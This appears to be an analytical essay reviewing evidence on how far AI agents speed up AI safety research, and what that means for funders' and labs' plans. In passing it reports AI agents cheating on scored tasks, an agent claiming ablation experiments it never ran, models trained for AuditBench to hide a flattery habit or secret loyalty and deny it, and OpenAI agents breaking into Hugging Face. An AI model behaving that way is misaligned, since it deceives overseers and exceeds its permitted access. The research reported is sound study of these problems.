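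The tasks included choosing training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. A person or AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate coding agent did all the programming, which distinguished skill at choosing experiments from skill at writing code. Each person or model had 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip.

The main measure was how much computing time the model and the expert each needed to reach the same score. A model that needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 would be twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282.

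This is good evidence that AI can choose experiments well when the goal is clear, but the 2.3x saving is in computing time, not researchers' time. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb for AI companies, which gives compute an exponent of 0.45, running every experiment 2.3 times as efficiently would speed up progress by about 1.45x (about 1.1x to 1.9x across the confidence interval). This estimate assumes the result applies to all of a company's experiments, including ones that need thousands of chips.

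Jaffe and Sherburn also made the goal less clear on four of the tasks by withholding the scoring method and telling Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, only that a score existed. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert level. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts working without it. But everyday research is usually more like this version of the test, since researchers often have to work out how to measure progress.

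In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, a weakness that matters for safety research. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas among 540 final submissions by AI models, but the experts' submissions contained none either, perhaps because the tasks didn't require any.

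### When there is no answer key

Interpretability seems well suited to agents because the experiments run entirely on a computer, and an agent can test an explanation by changing part of the model and observing the effect. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that links each explanation to specific tests and records the results. But it is hard to know whether the final explanation is right.

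One way to judge an agent's findings is to compare them with what human experts found. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* for circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that work together on a task. For example, a model given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Some components detect that "John" appears twice, and others copy the remaining name.

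Haklay and colleagues took six circuits from published papers, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components in each, and asked it to explain what each component did. The agent looked at the first results, proposed three to five explanations, designed experiments to tell them apart, and repeated this until it accepted an explanation. It used its tools about 14 times per component on average. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

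The agent did fairly well by this standard, but no better than a model that received a fixed set of results and explained them in one step. Haklay and colleagues found that the scores were unreliable, so this comparison does not show that designing experiments added nothing.

Claude had memorized at least one of the circuits. When asked about the circuit in the "Mary and John" example, Claude listed the components and their roles without running any experiments. It could also guess roughly how another circuit worked. To check whether Claude was using the evidence at all, the researchers gradually replaced the experimental results with scrambled ones. Its explanations got much worse once most of the data was scrambled, so memory can't fully account for them.

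Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. One paper had labeled a component as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word). In a wider test on 150 texts, the component's attention was strongest on the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this result would lose points for disagreeing with the paper.

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't need a human answer. If two components do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's output. They used it to check whether components the agent had grouped together behaved alike. The agent's groups were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. The test can show that a grouping makes sense, but not that the agent's description of the group is correct.

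Researchers can also test agents on problems whose answers they planted themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and to deny them when asked. An agent then investigated each model and could make up to ten guesses about what had been hidden. At least one guess was correct about 37% of the time when the agent used ordinary conversation, and more than 50% of the time when it used the best tools.

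Some tools revealed clear evidence of the hidden behavior when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, but didn't help the agent find it. The agent often went back to ordinary conversation after using a tool five or ten times, or saw the evidence and failed to recognize what it meant. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior, so we can't infer from the 50% success rate how often an agent would find a problem that arose by itself.

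Other tests also found that agents are weak at interpreting results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could design comparisons to rule out false explanations but often misread the measurements. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), agents had tools for reading a model's internal activity and were asked to predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. They predicted no better than agents that had only read the conversation.

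### Choosing a problem and working without a score

In both of Anthropic's experiments, people had already decided what to study. Choosing well is a large part of research, and AI seems to be worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two safety research proposals was better, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

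With only 92 pairs of proposals, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also questioned whether the comparison was fair, because the researchers could discuss and revise their choices, while the models couldn't. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. I take this as weak evidence that AI is worse than people at choosing safety projects, and somewhat stronger evidence that people find it hard too.

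Agents may also struggle when they have a good question but no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days and $3,000 of AI usage, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

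The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall ratings of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had suggested good research directions, many of them close to what the authors had done, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems along the way, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

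Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. In an essay on the study, AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that the team is known for its position in the debate over whether AI will automate AI research, which could have influenced its choices. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, so the result doesn't seem specific to one setup, though newer models may do better.

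The same generation of Claude beat safety researchers' proposals in one experiment and produced two rejected papers in another. The tasks differed in several ways, but I think much of the contrast is because only the first experiment gave the agents a score. An agent can use a score to try 150 methods and keep the best, even if it has no idea which will work. Otherwise it has to judge for itself whether a result is good, which the agents in Greenblatt's safety projects also did badly.

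People disagree about how much of alignment research can be scored reliably. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April report, is optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay on his blog. He suggests writing down criteria for good work, letting agents optimize for them, and then fixing the criteria wherever the agents find loopholes. If this works, agents could take on many problems that now look too vague for them.

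Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* about loopholes that nobody notices. They argue that much of alignment research consists of tasks that people can't supervise well, and that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. The April study supports both sides to some extent. The researchers caught cheating and disqualified it, but they hadn't foreseen any of the tricks, even on a problem with correct answers to check against.

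*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests starting with empirical work and using agents to test and improve the methods people need to evaluate less clear-cut research. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a method that lets a weak supervisor reliably train a strong model could help people train agents on work that is hard to score. But the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that the April methods aren't ready for this.

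### The human time behind an agent's result

Even where the score is good, the speedup depends on how long people spend building the test and checking the agents' results. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with those ideas themselves would have, but they don't report how many hours it took. They expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

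Goodfire found that human checking was the main bottleneck in interpretability. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a talk by Chenhao Tan, describes an agent that claimed to have removed parts of a model to test their importance, but its code showed that it had not. A reviewer who read only the write-up would have missed this.

The low price of agent time can make it easy to overlook how much human time these experiments take. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in AI usage, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. But the agents in that study produced 1,601 methods, and a person who spent just 15 minutes reading about each would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks. People can save most of that time by reading only about the highest-scoring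 methods, provided they trust the score as a measure of which methods are best.

A hypothetical example shows how to calculate the uplift from such an experiment. Suppose a team would need 60 working days to match the agents' result by hand. With agents, the team spends 15 days building a test that is hard to cheat on and five days checking the best methods, so the uplift is 3x (60 ÷ 20). If the team can reuse the test for a second problem of the same size, both problems take 25 days instead of 120, and the uplift rises to 4.8x. If the test has a loophole and the team must start again, the uplift on the first problem falls to 1.5x (60 ÷ 40). Anthropic could provide a real figure by publishing the hours its researchers spent on each step and their estimates of how long they would have needed to get the same result by hand.

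The effect on a whole team also depends on how much of its work is suitable for agents. If suitable problems used to take up a fifth of the team's time, and agents now solve them with no human effort, the uplift on old tasks is only 1.25x. The team could get more out of its agents by moving to problems that are easier to score, but the gain would be smaller than it seemed if those problems mattered less for safety.

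## Testing a plan against the measured gains

To test a plan that relies on AI to speed up safety research, a reader needs to know how large a speedup it assumes, when it needs that speedup, what kind of work is involved and how the speedup is measured. The reader can then look for the closest evidence for that work and that measure. If people already get the assumed speedup, the plan relies on today's gain; otherwise, it needs evidence that the gain will grow enough to make up the difference.

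Suppose five researchers write in a grant application that within 18 months AI will let them do the work of fifteen. They are claiming a 3x speedup, and they compare themselves to a larger team rather than a faster one, so the closest measure is parallel labor acceleration. They should also say whether the fifteen people would be working without AI. If they mean fifteen people with today's tools, and those tools already give a 1.5x speedup, they are claiming 4.5x over working without AI.

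On the easier reading, the plan requires the team to reach 3x its output without AI. Nobody has run a trial on a team like this. The nearest evidence is the whole-day estimate of 1.4x for METR's staff on their old mix of tasks, and the median gains in value of 1.4x to 2x in METR's survey. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic is higher, at 2.5x, but a small grantee can't expect the same access to models and computing power. If the team spent about half its time coding before AI, a fair guess for today is 1.5x, so its output has to double in 18 months. The applicants can't support that doubling by describing how useful their agents already are.

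It also helps to ask what happens if the growth never comes. At a 1.5x speedup, the five researchers would finish half of what they promised. That might be acceptable if they do the essential half first, but not if the project has no value until its last stage is finished.

A plan for a whole AI company to progress twice as fast probably needs much more than a doubling of its researchers' output, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa guesses that a company's overall research and development will go twice as fast once its researchers get about 3.5x as much done, which Kwa thought in July could happen in the next year or so. Greenblatt's rule of thumb requires more than 5x.

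### What OpenAI's goal depends on

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the dates for both of the company's automation goals in October 2025, according to eWeek. By its own measurements, OpenAI met the first goal on time, eleven months later. This is some evidence that OpenAI can forecast what its systems will be able to do, although the company both defined "research intern" and judged the result.

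The goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher, with no stated speedup. In 2026, people still had to step in during most of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, so the plan depends mainly on the agents becoming more capable.

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, and hopes this will help solve alignment. But the same system may not help both kinds of research equally. In the experiments with automated researchers, agents did well when they had a score to improve and much worse when they had to judge their own results. OpenAI could test the safety half of its plan by measuring, every few months until 2028, how many hours its alignment staff spend on each result they trust.

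The company itself is cautious about that half. It wrote in September that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

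OpenAI's fallback is to slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough, and it has some experience of doing so. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It then found signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and on August 7 it restricted work on Astra to more secure environments.

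In the week after that restriction, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analyzed. Computing power used for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their training and experiments to models the restriction didn't cover. Slowing one model may therefore give safety staff more time to study it without slowing the company's overall research much. A plan that relies on a pause to let safety research catch up needs to account for where the freed computing power will go.

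### Coefficient Giving's spending

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, is increasing its funding by a larger factor than any measured speedup from AI assistance. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of this grantmaking expects the 2026 total to pass $1 billion. Commitments for August alone came to $352 million, slightly more than for all of 2025.

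One stated reason is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. The head of grantmaking does too, largely because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal day-to-day use of AI. None of this measures how much faster safety teams work. METR's first trial is a reason to distrust personal use in particular as a way for a funder to estimate productivity.

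But Coefficient Giving uses these observations to argue that time is short, which is a different claim. A funder who believes time is short can justify spending more whether AI speeds up safety research by 1.2x or 3x. Coefficient Giving also considers most of its work worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer. The size of the speedup matters more for deciding how to divide the money. If it is small, a grantee that wants to do much more research has to hire, but if it is large, the grantee may do better to buy computing power. Coefficient Giving is encouraging grantees to consider bigger budgets for both computing and salaries.

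The other reason is that a wave of new donors may arrive, and Coefficient Giving wants organizations to be ready to use the money well. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argues that resources they get today are worth more than resources they get in two years. This is an argument against postponing work until AI can do it more cheaply.

Two of Coefficient Giving's large grants mostly fit this reasoning. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years to expand. Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three years and is roughly tripling its capacity. The funder doesn't justify either grant by saying AI will do the work.

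### Whether the Resolution grant assumes automation

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, is much closer to a bet on automation. Resolution is a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Pirate Wires (2026), it was founded in June and the grant was announced in early July.

Resolution combines mathematical theory with experiments, aiming to give stronger reasons to believe that a system will stay aligned in situations where it hasn't been tested. According to its launch post, "most expected impact comes from high success at automation", which will take a lot of AI usage. It plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and to raise at least ten times its initial funding if it shows that it can explore many research questions in parallel.

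Resolution will get a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. It could receive the full grant without showing that its agents speed up alignment research. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant, so it had little time to measure anything new. Before paying the remaining $52 million, it could still ask for measurements such as the number of results that survive checking per month of staff time.

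Measuring the gains matters because heavy AI use is expensive. If sixty people each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, about $600 a day at public prices, the bill would be roughly $9 million a year. At the level of OpenAI's top tenth, $7,000 a day, it would be about $105 million a year, nearly the whole base grant. The smaller budget leaves plenty of money for people even if agents are less useful than hoped, but the larger one would make sense only if they were very productive.

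Resolution gives two pieces of evidence that the time is right. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and can now run experiments. AI models have also begun to do research mathematics, for example by disproving a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. AI has become much better at mathematics since Resolution wrote this. But this evidence shows what AI can do, not how much it speeds up an alignment team's work.

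The founders acknowledge that research also takes judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that AI has less of this judgment than the best human researchers. They plan to have experienced people steer the agents and to check ideas against both proofs and experiments, so that a mistake would have to pass both checks. They expect to begin with ordinary work, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check another's. They are still "not confident that automation will work in time".

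So the grantee's plan assumes automation and relies on growth. Two things limit the damage if the growth doesn't come. Resolution is hiring experienced researchers who could do useful work with today's tools, and it is pursuing several approaches at once because it doesn't think any single one is very likely to succeed.

### A grant that ARIA dropped

A funder takes a different risk when it cancels work because it expects AI companies to make that work unnecessary. ARIA (2025), a British public research funder, had planned a single £18 million grant under its Safeguarded AI programme, which develops tools for proving mathematically that a system is safe. The winner would have built specialized AI systems to use those tools.

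In November 2025, ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025): "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". His evidence was that the last four or five leading models had all done better than he expected, both in general and on METR's tests of how long a software task AI can complete. ARIA decided to expand the toolkit instead, so that future models from any company could use it.

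This plan only needs leading models to acquire certain abilities, not safety researchers to become faster, so a trend in abilities is the right type of evidence. It is less clear how closely the trend matches the abilities the plan needs, because METR's tests cover software tasks and ARIA needs AI that can write mathematical specifications and proofs. ARIA's revised plan cites another software result, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit without help. People would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, so the exact speedup is very uncertain.

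Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives reasons to be cautious about METR's trend. The headline figure is the length of task that AI completes half the time. By METR's rule of thumb, AI always completes about a third of tasks of that length, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest, so more attempts help only with the middle third. The people METR timed were also new to the code, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time.

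The trend also depends heavily on the type of task. In an estimate published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt puts the length of easy-to-check software tasks that AI can handle at about 20 times METR's figure. Greenblatt had expected only about 4 times, and now forecasts faster AI progress this year. But for randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, Greenblatt thinks the length AI can handle is below METR's figure.

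ARIA's work is closer to the first kind, because a small trusted program can check a finished proof. The same evidence therefore seems to support ARIA's decision better than it would support a decision to stop hiring conceptual alignment researchers. People still have to decide whether the proved statement accurately describes the real system.

Other organizations have made smaller changes. Africa reports, from conversations with people in the field, that one group is spending millions more on computing for safety research. LASR and FAR, two safety research organizations, have early schemes to automate some of their projects. These accounts are second-hand and include no measured gains. The changes are easier to reverse than a cancelled grant, since an organization can cut its computing budget within months if the agents don't help.

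### Whether safety research will speed up later than other AI research

Many of these plans would fail if AI sped up safety research only after everything else. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. The forecast is based on scoring ten areas on seven factors, such as how easily researchers can tell whether an idea worked and how much the work depends on computing power. A higher overall score means AI will probably speed up that area sooner.

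| Research area | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Making training and use of models cheaper | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Training after the initial stage | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| Preventing harm from misaligned models | Safety | 5.78 |
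| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Better methods for initial training | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Supervising work people can't easily judge | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The average scores are 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety. The gap comes mainly from feedback, because a capabilities researcher can usually see a number improve. Safety research scores better on computing power because it needs less, and the author gave these two factors equal weight. The safety areas would catch up on average only if computing power counted for a little more than twice as much, so the order is fairly robust to that weight. The scores themselves are rough, since the author spent about a week on the forecast and averaged personal judgments with ratings from AI models.

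One reader pointed out that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. They gave the transformer, the design behind current language models, as a counterexample because it opened up a new range of abilities. The author agreed that the forecast would matter much less if highly capable AI comes from a new approach rather than improvements to current models.

Another reader expected capabilities research to lose some of its advantage in getting fast feedback, because once AI can work for weeks, testing whether a new model is better may also take weeks, while many safety experiments can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. This seems right for some work on agents, but work on making models cheaper to run would still get fast feedback, because researchers hold the model's abilities constant and measure only the cost.

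The forecaster gave alignment theory, the kind of work Resolution is relying on, the lowest score in the table, barely more than 1 out of 10 for feedback. Resolution argues that theory has more ways to check whether a result is true than research aimed only at raising a benchmark score. They may be thinking of different steps. A proof can show that a theorem is true, and AI's progress in mathematics supports Resolution's argument about that step. But a proof can't show that the theorem applies usefully to a real AI model, which may be why the forecaster's score is so low.

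A plan for safety research to catch up with capabilities research needs more than equal speedups. If ten people work on safety and a hundred on capabilities, and AI makes all of them three times as productive, capabilities research still gets ten times as much work. The forecaster suggests changing this by, for example, giving safety researchers early access to new models and building more tests that measure safety progress.

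In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, objects more broadly to the argument that current AI is aligned well enough to take over alignment research from here. Barak thinks alignment needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to people's intentions, and that finding them will take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea from an AI. AI can help with these experiments but "will not be a magic bullet".

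Barak also argues that researchers can't wait for AI to solve the problem, because people keep using AI where mistakes do more harm, including in AI research itself. This objection would hold even if the uplift were large, since a solution can't prevent harm that happens before it arrives.

Barak is fairly optimistic in other ways. Models have become more aligned as they have grown more capable, though not fast enough for the rising stakes. Researchers can also use models to monitor one another, because there has been little sign of models scheming or colluding. If that changed, Barak warns, researchers would struggle even to measure alignment, and a plan that relied on AI to check safety work done by AI would lose its main safeguard.

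### How earlier multipliers held up

The AI Futures Project published its assumed speedups in advance and later graded them, which makes them a useful test. *AI 2027*, the scenario it released in April 2025, put the speedup of AI research at 1.13x that month and projected 1.30x for December. The AI Futures Project later concluded that its early-2025 figure was too high, partly because METR hadn't yet published its first trial. Its revised estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. Taken literally, this means AI was adding about 13% to the pace of research in December rather than the projected 30%.

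Changes like this can move a forecast by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant part of the difference came from assuming smaller speedups in the years before full automation.

But the group's broader forecast has been more accurate than its multipliers. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027. A plan based on the scenario would have greatly overestimated the speedup in 2025, but would have been roughly right about where AI was heading.

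The group now estimates growth by tracking uplift minus one, the gain over unassisted work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, puts coding uplift at leading companies at 2x and expects the gain to double every five months. At that rate, coding uplift would be 1 + 2^(12/5), or about 6.3x, after a year. The median respondent in METR's survey also started from 2x but forecast only 2.5x a year later. The survey figures cover the value of all work rather than coding alone, which explains some of the difference.

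Kokotajlo's growth rate relies heavily on Anthropic's staff surveys, whose estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The first figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean for 130 volunteers. Alone, these figures imply that the gain doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to five months, partly because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date and partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

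Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that exaggeration by staff can't explain the rise unless it has grown too. But even constant exaggeration can distort the doubling time, because when uplift is close to 1x, a small error in it is a large error in the gain. If staff always overstated uplift by a factor of 1.2, the true figures would be 1.04x and 3.3x, and the gain would have doubled about every five weeks. If they overstated it by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the first figure would be a slowdown, so the gain would have no doubling time.

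The five researchers in the earlier illustration need their output to double in 18 months. If uplift grows by 25% a year, as METR's respondents forecast, doubling takes about three years, and the team misses its deadline by more than a year and a half. If coding uplift instead follows Kokotajlo's trend and the rest of the job gets no faster, the team meets its deadline. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, a team that used to spend half its time coding doubles its output when coding uplift rises from 2x to 8x, which takes about 14 months on that trend.

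### When it pays to wait

If AI will reduce the work a task takes next year, it might be better to put the task off. For example, using the medians from METR's survey, 2x for 2026 and 2.5x for 2027, a task that would take ten person-months without AI would take five now or four in a year. If the result is worth *V* today and a share *k* of that in a year, each person-month produces *V*/5 now or *kV*/4 later. Waiting is therefore better only if the result keeps more than 80% of its value.

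In general, the share it must keep is today's uplift divided by next year's. The answer changes a lot with the forecast and the type of work:

| Assumption about the next year | Growth in output per person | Value the task must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift grows from 2x to 2.5x | 1.25x | 80% |
| The same, with fixed computing power and a labor exponent of 0.55 | 1.13x | 88% |
| Coding follows Kokotajlo's trend, and the work was half coding before AI | 1.77x | 56% |
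| Coding follows Kokotajlo's trend, and the work is all coding | 3.14x | 32% |

An evaluation for a model that a company will release next month would lose nearly all its value in a year, so it fails the test in every row. A better tool for reading transcripts might keep 60% of its value. Waiting to build the tool would make sense only under Kokotajlo's forecast. The 2.5x in the first row is uncertain, and METR found that it rises somewhat with very strict filters for careless answers.

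The calculation suits a funder, who can keep the money until next year. A research lead can't save this year's staff hours that way, and has to decide which task to do first. Suppose a team has an engineering task and a conceptual task that would each take ten months without AI. Uplift on the engineering task is 2x this year and 2.5x next year, while uplift on the conceptual task stays at 1.2x. If whichever task comes second gets next year's uplift, the two tasks take 12.3 months in total with the conceptual task first, compared with 13.3 months with the engineering task first. If both tasks are equally urgent, the team should start with the one whose uplift won't grow.

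Some work is more valuable if people do it early. A good test for an alignment failure lets agents work on that failure as soon as they are able to, and Wen and colleagues expected designing such tests to become the main bottleneck. Hiring is similar, if Coefficient Giving is right that organizations need time to grow. ARIA's case was different because AI companies would pay for the capabilities it needed, so waiting would cost it almost no money. Its decision depended instead on how likely the capabilities were to arrive and how much harm a delay would do if they didn't.

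### Hasty plans or slow measurement

These organizations cite what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how useful it feels, but none cites a measured speedup in a safety team. METR's first trial and the AI Futures Project's revision both showed that people had overestimated the gain when they relied on such evidence. Wiblin adds that the messy, long-running parts of AI research could lag behind coding by many years. If so, the plans assume larger gains than anyone has measured, and safety projects will need more people and time than their budgets allow.

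There is also a good case that the measurements are out of date. Wiblin recounts how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop in October 2025, then said two months later that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. METR's late-2025 trial covered the months around that change, and by July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale for task length. A funder who had waited for a clean trial would have lost a year and might still be waiting.

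The delay can matter. Suppose a study finds an uplift of 2x but comes out six months after its data were collected. If uplift grows 25% a year, the current figure would be about 2.2x. On Kokotajlo's trend for coding, it would be 3.3x, so someone who assumed 3x for coding today could be right despite the published 2x.

Delay is a weaker excuse for safety research as a whole, because there is no older figure to update. Organizations could also get a rough figure within a few months from records of their own finished work. Until then, it makes sense to require stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to undo. A team that buys more AI usage on weak evidence can stop if the money turns out to be wasted. Before canceling a research program or turning away experienced researchers, however, a team should have evidence from its own kind of work, because rebuilding may take years.
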